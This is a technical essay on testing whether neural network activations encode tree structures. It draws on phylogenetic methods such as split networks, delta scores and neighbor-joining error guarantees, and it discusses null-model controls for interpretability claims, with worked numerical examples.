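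The square has two such splits, each of weight 1. One separates A and B from C and D, and the other separates B and C from D and A. No tree contains both. A split network draws each split as a set of parallel edges, so these two splits form a box, which here is the original square. When all the splits are compatible, the network has no boxes and is a tree.

Bandelt and Dress applied the method to lysozyme, an enzyme, from six mammals. Of the splits that separated more than one animal from the others, the heaviest grouped the rat with the horse, with a weight of 7.0, and the next grouped the horse with the cow, at 5.5. No tree can contain both splits, so a tree-building program would have had to drop at least one, and its output would not have shown the omission. Bandelt and Dress concluded that no tree inferred from these data would be reliable.

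Part of the distances usually fits no split, and Bandelt and Dress treat this residue as noise. It typically made up 10 to 30 percent of the total distance in their RNA data and easily exceeded 50 percent for random distances. Their method finds relatively few splits in large data sets because a single bad quartet can eliminate a split. For those data sets, researchers usually use Bryant and Moulton's Neighbor-Net, which adapts neighbor joining to produce networks and can handle several hundred items. On the data that include Sranan, it produces one split that groups Sranan with English and another that groups it with Dutch.

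*Networks of lexical borrowing and lateral gene transfer* describes these methods as unbiased about tree-likeness, in contrast to neighbor joining. They can return something other than a tree, but NeighborNet can return only splits that divide one circular arrangement of the items into two arcs. If eight concepts cover every combination of three yes-or-no properties, no circular arrangement accommodates the splits for all three properties. NeighborNet can also overfit, so Gray and colleagues removed the splits with the smallest weights before interpreting their networks.

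### The Tree of Life dispute

Biologists have argued for decades about what follows when the data don't fit a tree. Bacteria inherit genes from their parent cells but also pick up genes from unrelated species (lateral gene transfer), so different genes in the same bacterium can have different family trees. In *Pattern pluralism and the Tree of Life hypothesis* (2007), Doolittle and Bapteste argued that biologists had never established that a single tree connects all life. They warned that an algorithm built to produce a hierarchy will always produce one, whether it is "imposed on or extracted from" the data.

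Their best illustration is a tree of French départements, based on how many common surnames each pair shares. The tree reflects some French history, and data on diet or speech might reproduce parts of it. But départements did not arise by splitting from earlier ones, so the branching points don't correspond to anything real. The same could be true of a tree of concepts decoded from a language model. Two methods may agree that "dog" and "wolf" belong together even if the model doesn't represent the branching point that joins them.

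Charles Kurland and colleagues had argued that biologists overestimate gene transfer because they mistake other anomalies for it. Doolittle and Bapteste accepted that this had happened. But they objected to treating the tree as the default that evidence of transfer has to overturn, since the question was whether the tree existed. They also pointed out that joining many genes into one long sequence makes a tree look more robust even when the data are random.

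They accepted that much of evolution has been tree-like and wrote that it would be perverse to deny this for animals. The biology blog Sandwalk (2007) replied that a branching tree can still represent most species evolution after about 2.5 billion years ago. A 2011 review, *How stands the Tree of Life*, reports another common objection, that abandoning the tree gives up too much because no well-organised alternative exists.

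That objection is weaker for activations. Grids, rings, stars and separate clusters are all well-defined alternatives to a tree, and some, like the square of colours and shapes, are as plausible. Biologists expect a tree because animals descend from common ancestors, but neural networks have nothing like that descent, so interpretability researchers have less reason to treat the tree as the default.

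### A language tree from a translation model

Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply neighbor joining to distances computed from a model's attention in *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages*. They had M2M-100, a model that translates among 100 languages, translate the same English news sentences into each of the other languages. For each translation, they recorded the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each English word. The distance between two languages is how far weight would have to move along the English sentence to turn one language's pattern into the other's, averaged over sentences and layers.

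Zhao and colleagues kept the 81 languages that passed a quality threshold, built a neighbor-joining tree, and compared the original distances with the path lengths in the tree. The correlation was 0.988. They conclude that the tree accurately summarizes the distances and is a reliable basis for linguistic analysis.

The tree approximates the table's 3,240 distances with only 159 branch lengths. A correlation of 0.988 means that path lengths in the tree account for about 97.6 percent of the variance in those distances. Neighbor joining would fit independent random distances far less well.

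But a correlation of 0.988 doesn't establish that the languages form groups. Suppose each language had its own degree of remoteness, and the distance between two languages were the sum of their remoteness values plus a small random error. The best description would be a star with 81 branches of different lengths and no groups. If the errors had a standard deviation about 15 percent as large as that of the distances, the star would correlate with the distances at 0.988. However, the remoteness values cancel out of δ, so it would average 0.5, as it does for pure noise, and the delta plot would show no grouping.

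Some of the languages do behave this way. Tamil and Amharic are far from almost every other language. Tamil's nearest neighbour is 2.53 away, while Czech and Slovak are 0.91 apart. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to distinctive scripts, scarce training data and poor translations. Belarusian is also unusually far from the other Slavic languages. The quality threshold was only 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a correct translation and 0.5 a flawed one, so the distances for the weakest languages may largely reflect failed translation. Languages like these widen the range of distances, and a tree can fit them with a long outer branch for each.

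Neighbor joining grouped the Romance languages together, and likewise the Slavic ones, although it received no information about language families. This is better evidence for groups than the correlation is. The distances clearly contain some real groups, but this doesn't establish whether a single tree describes how all 81 languages are related.

Two other features of the analysis don't show whether the distances resemble a tree. Zhao and colleagues divide the tree into seven major clusters, but they chose that number in advance, and the program searched for a cutting depth that would produce it. They also write that their distances provide a rigorous foundation for building a tree because the distances form a true metric, which means, among other things, that no detour is shorter than the direct distance. But tree reconstruction needs the four-point condition, which is much stricter. The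 square, for example, meets the detour requirement and has a δ of 1.

Neighbor joining placed Yiddish, a Germanic language, near the Austronesian branch, even though its distances to West Frisian (1.55) and Luxembourgish (1.61) are smaller than its distance to any Austronesian language (at least 1.63). Zhao and colleagues explain that the algorithm also uses each language's average distance to all the others, which is high both for Yiddish and for the Austronesian languages near it in the tree. They recommend checking the tree against the original distances.

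On a true tree with branches of unequal length, an item's nearest neighbour may belong to a different group, which is why the algorithm makes this adjustment. A better check than comparing nearest neighbours is to take Yiddish, another Germanic language and two Austronesian ones, and see which of the three sums is smallest and how close the other two are to each other. Repeating this with different languages would show whether the distances consistently support the tree's placement of Yiddish, consistently contradict it, or are too noisy to decide.

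A delta plot would extend the check to all 1,663,740 quartets, using distances that Zhao and colleagues already have. An average near 0.5 would mean that most of the tree's internal branches have little support, whatever the correlation. An average of 0.2 or 0.3 would put the distances among the more tree-like of the published language data sets, although the comparison is rough because those data sets mostly use shared vocabulary. The scores for individual languages would also distinguish between two explanations for Tamil. If Tamil is just remote, its quartets should fit a tree about as well as those of other languages, but if its distances are mostly noise, its score should be close to 0.5.

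A split network would be most useful where languages have influenced their neighbours. Finnish and Estonian are related to Hungarian, but in this model they are closer to Lithuanian and Latvian, which are unrelated to them but spoken nearby. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of borrowed vocabulary. If the distances also partly reflect their common ancestry with Hungarian, the network would show both groupings as a box, as it does for Sranan, while the neighbor-joining tree can contain only one.

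## How much error and distortion tree recovery survives

Even when a tree underlies the distances, the decoder receives only measurements of them, which contain errors. These errors can be random, as when the researcher averages over too few prompts, or systematic, as when the researcher measures plain lengths but squared lengths would have fitted the tree. Phylogenetics has exact results on how much of each kind of error a tree-building method can tolerate. These results all assume that a true tree exists, so they are not evidence that one does.

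### How neighbor joining works

Take four items, u, v, x and y. An internal edge of length 0.2 separates u and v from x and y. The outer branches are 4 long for u and x, and 1 long for v and y. The distances are then:

| | v | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | 5 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| **v** | | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| **x** | | | 5 |

The two closest items, v and y, belong to different groups and are close only because both have short branches. Neighbor joining corrects for this by subtracting each item's total distance to all the others. Levy, Yoshida and Pachter, in *Neighbor Joining with Phylogenetic Diversity Estimates*, write the algorithm out in full. In outline:

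1. For every pair, calculate Q(i, j) = (n − 2)d(i, j) − R(i) − R(j), where n is the number of items and R(i) is the sum of all distances from i.
2. Merge the pair with the lowest Q into a new item m. Its distance to any other item k is ½[d(i, k) + d(j, k) − d(i, j)].
3. Repeat until the tree is complete.

Here R is 18.4 for u and x, and 12.4 for v and y. Q is −20.8 for the pairs (u, v) and (x, y), and −20.4 for every other pair, including (v, y). Neighbor joining therefore first merges one of the two correct pairs, and either choice leads to the right tree.

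Neighbor-joining always returns the correct tree when it is given exact tree distances, but with any other distances it is a heuristic. *On the optimality of the neighbor-joining algorithm* (Eickmeyer, Huggins and colleagues, 2007) describes it as a greedy search for the tree with the smallest total length, according to a particular formula. It can miss that tree because it makes the merge that looks best at each step and never revisits earlier merges.

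### The half-edge guarantee

Kevin Atteson proved in 1999 that neighbor joining returns the right tree if every distance is wrong by less than half the length of the shortest internal edge (a safety radius of ½). In the example, the guarantee requires every distance to be off by less than 0.1, although the distances go up to 8.2. The lengths of the outer branches don't affect the guarantee, because adding the same amount to all of one item's distances leaves the tree unchanged.

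No method that works from distances can have a larger safety radius. For example, two trees can have the same four leaves, u, v, x and y, and edges that all have length 1. In the first tree, which groups u with v, d(u,v) and d(x,y) are 2 and the other four distances are 3. In the second, which groups u with x, d(u,x) and d(v,y) are 2 and the others are 3. If we average the two tables of distances, every entry is within 0.5 of its value in both trees, so a method that always recovered the correct tree despite errors of 0.5 would have to return both trees at once.

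A single very short internal edge makes this guarantee nearly useless for the whole tree. Atteson therefore conjectured a separate guarantee for each edge, which Mihaescu, Levy and Pachter proved in *Why Neighbor-Joining Works*. Neighbor joining recovers an edge if the error in every distance is less than a quarter of that edge's length. Recovering an edge means that the resulting tree divides the items into the same two groups as that edge does. Suppose an internal edge of length 4 separates animals from tools in a tree of concepts, and the edges among the animals are 0.2 long. With errors of 0.9, neighbor joining is sure to separate animals from tools, but it may group the animals wrongly. A quarter is the limit for neighbor joining, because Atteson had found a case where it fails with slightly larger errors.

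### Why neighbor joining usually does better

These are worst-case guarantees, and Levy and colleagues found that distances rarely met Atteson's condition even where neighbor joining usually succeeded. Gascuel and Steel (2014), in *A 'stochastic safety radius' for distance-based tree reconstruction*, give a simple illustration. Take four items and let the six distances have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half the internal edge. All six errors stay within Atteson's limit only about 10 percent of the time. Yet the smallest of the three sums from the previous section, which is what neighbor joining uses for four items, identifies the right tree at least 95 percent of the time. (The paper prints 98 percent, but its formula gives 95.)

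Averaging also helps when there are more items. Mihaescu and colleagues show that choosing the lowest Q is the same as choosing the pair with the strongest average support across all the quartets that contain it. A bad distance affects only some of those quartets, so the right pair can still have the strongest average support. In one of their examples, the tree has five items and a shortest internal edge of 1, and they change a single distance from 6 to 3. This error is six times Atteson's limit, and at least one quartet now supports the wrong grouping, but neighbor joining still returns the right tree.

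Mihaescu and colleagues also prove that if the distances favour the right grouping in every quartet, neighbor joining returns the right tree for up to seven items. For larger trees, their proof needs a further condition on how strongly the quartets support their groupings. They give an eight-item distance table that favours the right grouping in every quartet, yet neighbor joining still merges the wrong pair. In their simulations of DNA along trees of 20 species, the two conditions held with sequences about a tenth as long as Atteson's condition required.

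Gascuel and Steel wanted a measure that predicts how methods do on large trees. They assume independent normal errors with standard deviation

σ = c / √(ln n)

and ask how large c can be, in units of the shortest internal edge, if the method is still to recover the whole tree with near certainty as n grows. That value is the method's stochastic safety radius. Insisting on Atteson's condition would limit c to ¼. Gascuel and Steel prove that a simple quartet method reaches at least 0.71 and that no method can exceed 1. In their simulations on random trees, neighbor joining recovered the whole tree this often:

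| c | 30 items | 90 items | 270 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 93.6% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| 1.33 | 60.6% | 61.6% | 56.0% |

Even in the worst of these cases, about 98 percent of the individual branches were right. Whether neighbor joining's radius is exactly 1 was still an open question when the paper was written. The classical radius is a poor guide to choosing a method. Neighbor joining and an algorithm that adds items to a growing tree one at a time both have a classical radius of ½, but at c = 1 with 810 items, neighbor joining recovered 97 percent of the trees and the other algorithm recovered 80 percent.

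For the 81 languages in the translation-model study, c = 1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.48 times the shortest internal edge. A researcher can estimate the standard deviation by recomputing the distances from different samples of sentences. The comparison is only rough because Gascuel and Steel assume independent errors, whereas an error in one item's activation vector affects all of that item's distances, usually by different amounts.

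Averaging distance tables can also distort the recovered tree. Eickmeyer and colleagues constructed two tables for five items, both of which give a tree that pairs 1 with 2 and 4 with 5. The average of the two tables gives a tree that pairs 1 with 5 and 2 with 4, which shares no internal grouping with the original tree. Both tables are very close to a tie between different trees, so this is unlikely when the groupings have strong support. But interpretability researchers often average over layers or attention heads, as the translation study did, and a grouping in the averaged tree may not appear in the tree for any single layer.

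### The same limit for spanning trees

Neighbor joining treats the items as the tips of a tree. In a dependency tree, every node is a word and the model has a vector for each word, so the minimum spanning tree is suitable. Its guarantee takes a few lines to derive.

Let w be the length of the shortest link in the true tree, and take any two words i and j that the tree does not link directly. The path between them has at least two links, so for every link e on that path

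d(i, j) ≥ length(e) + w

If the error in every distance is less than w/2, the measured d(i, j) is still greater than the measured length of every link on the path between i and j. A minimum spanning tree never includes a link that is longer than every link on another path between the same two nodes, so it contains none of the wrong links and the decoder returns the true tree.

The limit can't be raised, because three words in a chain have distances of 1, 1 and 2, and errors of 0.5 can turn all three into 1.5, which leaves no way to tell which word is in the middle. The constant is the same as in Atteson's theorem, but here w is the shortest link in the whole tree, including the outer links.

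Every link in a dependency tree has length 1, so distance errors below 0.5 guarantee a perfect UUAS. In the table for "The old dog chased cats", the largest error was 0.3, so the decoder had to return the right tree. It also follows that any sentence with an imperfect UUAS has at least one distance that is off by 0.5 or more.

Most distances can be wrong by far more than this without changing the recovered tree. If two words are five links apart and the links themselves are measured correctly, the decoder could link the two words only if their measured distance fell from 5 to below 1. Overestimating the distance between unlinked words does no harm. The errors that matter most are overestimates for linked words and underestimates for words two links apart, such as "The" and "old".

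Recovery is also guaranteed for individual links under certain conditions. Removing a link e splits the tree into two parts. For any other pair of words with one in each part, the path between them contains e and at least one link touching e. The decoder is therefore sure to find e if the errors are below half the length of the shortest link touching e. The length of e itself doesn't matter, whereas in neighbor joining an edge's own length determines how much error its recovery can tolerate.

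### When some nodes have no vector

Biologists can rarely use the spanning-tree result, because they have DNA from living species but not from most of the ancestors at the branching points. *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2010) explains that an efficient algorithm by Chow and Liu finds the most likely tree when data are available for every node, but that the problem is NP-hard when some nodes are hidden, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm that always solves it.

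In an analysis of activations, a dependency tree has no hidden nodes, but phrase-structure trees and language trees can. The internal nodes of a phrase-structure tree are phrases and those of a language tree are ancestral languages, which usually don't have vectors of their own. A spanning tree can't represent hidden nodes. For u, v, x and y, it is the chain u–v–y–x, and none of the three links is an edge of the true tree.

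Neighbor joining has the opposite problem when every node has a vector. It makes every word a tip and adds nodes that correspond to nothing in the sentence. "Dog", which has three links, would end up on a branch of length zero, next to an added internal edge of about zero length. Atteson's guarantee only allows errors smaller than half the shortest edge, so it would allow almost no error here. The quarter-edge guarantee still applies to the longer edges, since the proof by Mihaescu and colleagues allows junctions with any number of branches.

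Concept hierarchies often mix observed and hidden nodes. A model may have vectors for "dog", "wolf" and "animal" but none for a category in between. Choi and colleagues designed two algorithms for such trees. One of them, CLGrouping, starts with a minimum spanning tree over the observed nodes. As *Learning loopy graphical models with latent variables* (2012) describes it, the algorithm then adds hidden nodes one neighbourhood at a time, using quartets or another tree-building method.

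A hidden node is recoverable only if it has at least three neighbours. With two, it divides one edge into two shorter ones and leaves the distances among the observed nodes unchanged. If "dog" is the only observed animal below a hidden "canine" node, no algorithm can determine from the distances whether that node exists.

### A square root that changes the tree

Systematic distortion can defeat neighbor joining even when there is no noise at all. As the previous section mentioned, only multiplying by a constant and adding a constant keep all tree distances additive. Taking square roots is neither, and it has this effect on the four-item example:

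| Sum | Original distances | Square roots |
|---|---|---|
| d(u,v) + d(x,y) | 10 | 4.47 |
| d(u,x) + d(v,y) | 10.4 | 4.35 |
| d(u,y) + d(v,x) | 10.4 | 4.56 |

The smallest sum determines the grouping. The original distances correctly group u with v, but their square roots group u with x, the other item on a long branch. This happens because the middle sum contains the longest distance, 8.2, and square roots shrink long distances the most. With these outer branches, taking square roots gives the wrong grouping whenever the internal edge is shorter than 0.45.

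The minimum spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances, so it is the chain u–v–y–x both before and after the distortion. When every node has a vector, this protects the analysis from any distortion that preserves the order, at least when there is no noise. This helps little when nodes are hidden, because the chain was not the true tree even before the distortion.

Distortion can also create groups where there are none. If the internal edge shrinks to zero, the four items form a star, and the square roots of their distances give sums of 4.24, 4.47 and 4.47. These sums fit a tree perfectly, with a delta score of 0, but that tree groups the two long-branched items together solely because of the choice of distance.

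Retzlaff and Stadler give an example with a different distortion, in which distances level off toward an upper limit. The tree also has a long and a short branch on each side of a short internal edge, and the method again recovers the wrong grouping. Bounded measures such as cosine distance could distort activations in a similar way. Distortions that preserve the order of the distances are harmless if every tip is equally far from the root, as when species evolve at a constant rate. But there is no obvious reason why the concepts or languages in a model should be equally far from a common root.

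### Why squared lengths can fit a tree

For vectors, the square-root example is a realistic mistake, because squared length is the scale on which vectors can match a tree exactly. In *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings*, Layer and Rhodes (2016) prove this with a simple construction. Pick any node as a starting point and give each edge its own coordinate. A node's value on that coordinate is the square root of the edge's length if the edge lies between the node and the starting point, and 0 otherwise. Starting from "dog", the example sentence becomes:

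| | dog–The | dog–old | dog–chased | chased–cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **old** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **dog** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **chased** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **cats** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting "cats" from "The" gives (1, 0, −1, −1). Its squared length is 3, the number of links between the two words. Squared distance equals the number of links for any pair of nodes in any tree, because the edges on a path are at right angles to one another and, by Pythagoras' theorem, their squared lengths add up.

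Plain lengths add up only along a straight line. In the sentence, "dog" is one link from "The", "old" and "chased", which are all two links from each other. For plain lengths to match these link counts, "dog" would have to be the midpoint between "The" and "old" and also between "The" and "chased", which would put "old" and "chased" at the same point. The same problem arises at any observed node with three or more links, so if every node has a vector, plain lengths can match the link counts only when the tree is a chain.

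This is a good reason for Hewitt and Manning's probe to use squared lengths. Layer and Rhodes also show that an exact fit for n points needs exactly n − 1 dimensions, so 64 dimensions are enough for any tree of up to 65 words.

The argument may also apply without a probe. Suppose a model represented each concept as its parent's vector plus an independent offset. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the offsets would be nearly at right angles to each other, so the squared distances between concepts would nearly fit the hierarchy. Running neighbor joining on the unsquared distances would then mean using the square roots of tree distances, as in the example above. However, right angles alone are weak evidence for a hierarchy, because unrelated vectors in such a space are also nearly at right angles.

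When the right scale is unknown, Retzlaff and Stadler propose estimating it from the data by searching for the transformation that brings the distances closest to some tree. On distances from a simulated tree with 100 tips, this method recovered the distortion they had applied. With more noise the estimates became biased, and they do not consider the method ready for real data. Because the search picks the most tree-like version of the data, a good fit afterwards is partly a result of the search. A fair test of whether a tree exists would run the same search on random data for comparison.

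### Distances that fit the wrong tree

In the first square-root example, the delta score rises from 0 to 0.41, which would give a researcher who checked it some warning. Other branch lengths can lead to the wrong tree without that warning. For example, the outer branches could be 24 for u, 1 for v, 14 for x and 11 for y, with an internal edge of 1. After taking square roots, d(u,v) + d(x,y) and d(u,y) + d(v,x) are both exactly 10, while d(u,x) + d(v,y) is 9.85. The delta score is 0 because these distances fit the wrong tree perfectly.

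Huson and Steel (2004), in *Distances that Perfectly Mislead*, study this problem for DNA. The share of letters at which two sequences differ underestimates long distances, because a letter that has changed twice counts at most once. Huson and Steel work out exactly when these raw distances fit the wrong tree for four species under a standard model of evolution. They then simulated sequences that meet the conditions and built trees both from the raw distances and from distances corrected for repeated changes. Their measure of tree-likeness is 1 minus the delta score, so the results convert directly:

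| Sequence length | Raw distances: wrong tree | Delta score | Corrected distances: right tree | Delta score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 0.44 | 51% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 0.44 | 92% | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.22 | 100% | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.08 | 100% | 0.05 |

Each delta score is an average over the runs that returned the tree in question. As the sequences get longer, the raw distances become more tree-like but converge on the wrong tree. At 100,000 letters their delta score is 0.08, hardly different from the 0.05 of the corrected distances, so a researcher could not use the score to decide which tree to believe.

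Huson and Steel also prove, more generally, that for any two fully branching trees on the same items, some set of features fits only the first tree perfectly, while the distances calculated from those features fit only the second. This requires features with more than two possible values, because if all the features are on-or-off and fit one tree perfectly, counting the features on which two items differ gives distances that fit the same tree.

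Huson and Steel stress that distances fit the wrong tree perfectly only under special conditions, and that an absence of conflict should usually increase confidence. A perfect fit to the wrong tree requires a precise coincidence among the branch lengths, but an approximate coincidence is enough to produce a misleadingly good fit. A low delta score is therefore good evidence that the distances are tree-like, but weaker evidence that the tree is correct.

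### When a distorted distance is the better choice

*Stochastic errors vs. modeling errors in distance based phylogenetic reconstructions* (Doerr, Gronau and colleagues, 2012) shows that using the distance that fits a tree best in theory can make the results worse. It compares two ways of correcting DNA distances. Kimura's formula allows two kinds of letter change to occur at different rates, while the older Jukes-Cantor formula assumes that all changes are equally likely. When the rates differ, only Kimura's distances are additive, but they are noisier because the formula has to estimate two quantities from the data instead of one.

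Doerr and colleagues tested both on four-species trees with a long and a short branch on each side, the arrangement in which this kind of distortion does the most harm. The internal edge had length 0.2, the long branches had length 1, and the sequences had 1,000 letters. Jukes-Cantor still recovered the right tree more often when the long branches were less than 3.6 times the length of the short ones.

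The Jukes-Cantor model also did better on real data. Doerr and colleagues drew 40,000 sets of ten bacterial species and compared the resulting trees with a widely accepted reference tree. In 83.1 percent of the sets, the Jukes-Cantor tree was at least as close to the reference as the tree from a much more complex model that fit the sequences best. The reference tree may contain errors, but the simulations, where the true tree is known, gave a similar result.

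Some of this success may be luck. On a simulated tree of seven mammals, Jukes-Cantor slightly outperformed even a distance that used the true ratio of the two rates. Doerr and colleagues suspect that its distortion happened to favour that tree, as square roots do when both long branches are on the same side. On a more symmetric tree, Jukes-Cantor lost much of its advantage but still beat Kimura's formula.

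They also prove that a distortion is harmless if it is close enough to a straight line. It may deviate from the line by up to half the shortest edge, measured over the range of distances in the data and after rescaling to the original units. In the first square-root example the deviation is 0.24, over the limit of 0.1. For noisy data, they suggest comparing distances by the gap between the right sum and a wrong one, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. A distorted distance can narrow the gap and still have a higher ratio if it reduces the standard deviation proportionally more.

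More data reduces noise but not distortion. As the sequences grew in Huson and Steel's simulation, the corrected distances went from recovering the right tree 51 percent of the time to 100 percent, while the raw distances went from mostly wrong to always wrong. A researcher with fifty prompts may therefore do best with a simple, stable distance, even if it is slightly distorted. With fifty thousand prompts, distortion is the greater danger, so it is worth building the tree from both plain and squared lengths to see which groupings change.

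## Choosing controls that could prove the claim wrong

The recovery guarantees assume that a true tree exists. To test that assumption, a researcher needs a null model, a comparison case that lacks the claimed structure, such as a network with random weights. If the same analysis gives an equally good result on the null model, the original result is no evidence for the structure.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

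Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. A scan contains about 130,000 small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would make about 6,500 of them look active.

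*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar exercise with BERT, a language model. The team set all of its weights to random values and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some of the activations' main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

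Correcting for the number of tests removes this false discovery. The harder cases are scores that stay far above chance but are no higher than those from a random network. A random network still passes on information about its input. Each word has its own random vector, so reviews that contain "terrible" produce different activations from reviews that don't, and a probe can learn the difference. Other methods have the same weakness, including sparse autoencoders, which find apparently interpretable features in random transformers.

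The paper distinguishes four ways in which an analysis can fail, and all of them can affect a decoded tree:

- Estimation error: the tree changes with the choice of sentences or the random seed, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them.
- Misspecification: even the best tree fits the distances badly, which a delta score would reveal.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible trees fit equally well, and the decoder returns one of them.
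- Mismatch between the measurement and the claim: the researcher shows that a probe can read syntax from the activations, and reports that the model uses it.

Null models help most with the mismatch, because they show how much of a score can't be explained by the model's training. They don't solve non-identifiability, because if two trees fit the real activations equally well, a comparison with a random network can't show which is right.

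### Running the whole pipeline

The null model has to go through every step of the original analysis, including training the probe, choosing the layer, decoding and scoring. Skipping a step usually makes the real result look better than it is.

A probe trained on the real network's activations will do badly on a random network because it was fitted to different vectors, so its low score doesn't measure what a probe could extract from the random network. A fair comparison requires training a new probe on the random network's activations, with the same data and settings.

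A researcher who tries 24 layers and reports the best one benefits from luck. If the 24 scores were independent and normally distributed around the same average, the best would be about two standard deviations above it. The researcher should therefore also take the best of 24 scores for the null model. The same goes for the number of clusters, the cut-off for drawing a link, and anything else the researcher adjusted while looking at the results.

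The decoder must run on the null too, because the structure it adds depends on its input. The audit of spanning trees showed that trees built from random distances have almost no bias towards particular shapes, while trees built from random vectors have hubs.

### From null runs to a p-value

*Dead Salmons* proposes a standard test. The researcher runs the full analysis on the real network and on B null networks, then calculates

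p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If the real network were another draw from the null, it would have a 1 in B + 1 chance of scoring highest when compared with B null networks. With 19 null networks, the lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, and a single null network that matches or beats the real one raises the p-value to 0.10. With 99 null networks, up to four can match or beat the real one without the p-value exceeding 0.05.

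If 12 layers are tested separately, the simplest correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 null networks to reach. If only the best layer from each run, real or null, is compared, 19 null networks are again enough.

The team applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. When the probe predicted sentiment in film reviews, every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the randomised networks. A linear probe on 1,000 sentences therefore gave no evidence that training had produced a representation of sentiment, though BERT may still have one. When the probe predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed the test.

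The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small model Pythia-160m. Here the team kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors the model starts from for each token, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers explained clearly more than that. If the team had randomised the embeddings as well, the trained layers would have appeared to add geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

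### What each null keeps

A good null keeps everything that could explain the result without the claimed structure. The usual options differ in what they keep.

A shuffled-label control keeps the activations unchanged, gives each sentence the reference tree of another sentence of the same length, and retrains the probe. Any remaining success must come from memorising the training data or from what trees of that length have in common, such as many links between adjacent words. The test provides little evidence about the model, because shuffling breaks the connection between sentences and their trees regardless of where that connection came from.

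One control is to scramble the input, so that the trained model reads "cats old chased The dog" instead of "The old dog chased cats". If the decoder still links "old" to "dog", the link probably reflects how the two words usually go together, not the syntax of this sentence. If the link disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because scrambled text differs from the training data in many ways and may disturb the activations generally.

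Comparing a trained network with one that has **random weights** isolates the effect of training. This control also works when the decoder is a language model. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude inspected small networks to name the task each had learned. Some were untrained, and the prompt always offered "untrained" as an answer. If Claude confidently named a task for an untrained network, the answer came from its prior expectations.

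A checkpoint saved early in training may have learned which words are common and which occur together, but not yet how to do the task. If the decoded structure is already present in the checkpoint, it can't by itself explain the ability that appears later. These checkpoints are a stricter comparison than random weights, though developers publish them for only some models.

**Rotated representations.** Multiplying every activation vector by the same random rotation R changes the individual numbers but not the distances between vectors, since ‖Rhᵢ − Rhⱼ‖ = ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖. A tree decoded from those distances will be identical, so this control can't test a claim about the tree, though it can test whether single neurons stand for single concepts. *Same Fix, Different Weights* had a comparable problem with a control that reordered the hidden units without changing what the network computes. Claude's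 reading was supposed to stay the same, but the control turned out to be close to trivial.

**Synthetic vectors** give the researcher the most control over what the null keeps. Vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations vary just as much in every direction, but have no separate groups. Two tight clusters and one long cloud can have the same covariance, so this null is useful for testing claims about clusters. To keep information about word position, the researcher can replace each word's vector with the vector from the same position in another sentence of the same length. For "The old dog chased cats", the first vector would come from one five-word sentence and the second from another. Each vector is then realistic for its position, but the five no longer belong to one sentence, so a probe can recover only what can be inferred from position.

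Since each null tests one alternative explanation, a serious claim needs several. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) requires the real result to beat the 95th percentile of every family of nulls. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) runs its controls in sequence and drops a claim once it fails one, which saves effort, especially if the easiest controls to run come first.

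### A null that every concept passed

Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, show how much a weak null can exaggerate a result. They studied small networks that solve physics equations. Each network takes a position and a time and returns a quantity such as the temperature there. They trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden layers and looked for dictionary directions that tracked physical concepts, such as how steep the solution is at each point. They calculated these concepts from independent solutions of the equations, because anything calculated from the network's own output would automatically correlate with its last layer.

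Shuffling a concept's values across the evaluation points gives a control that is too easy to pass, because it destroys the concept's smoothness. Real concepts have similar values at neighbouring points, and so do the activations of almost any network. Every concept passed this test by more than five standard deviations, but with 4,000 points, the correlation between a direction and a shuffled concept has a standard deviation of only about 0.016, so a correlation of 0.08 is enough to reach five. Two unrelated smooth patterns often correlate much more strongly than that.

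Patil and colleagues therefore used 20 null networks, five untrained and 15 trained on other equations, each with its own autoencoder and probes. The best dictionary direction scored above the null networks' 95th percentile for 13 of 25 concepts, and a linear probe did so for 16. A single pass is weak evidence because one of the 20 null networks can still score higher, which would give a p-value of 2/21, or about 0.095. But at that rate, chance would produce only two or three passes out of 25.

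The comparison was most useful for the heat equation, where it ruled out an apparent finding. Probes recovered the concepts almost perfectly from every network, including the untrained ones. The trained network solves the equation with an error of 0.1 percent, but its solution is so smooth that a good probe score is not evidence of learning. By contrast, in a network trained on the Burgers equation, which describes shock waves, a probe explained 66 percent of the variance in the equation's diffusion term, compared with about 7 percent at the 95th percentile of the null distribution.

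The researchers then wrote down five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five held. One was that the size of the solution, which any network can represent, would not clearly beat the null. Predicting a failure was a good idea because it checks that the test doesn't pass everything.

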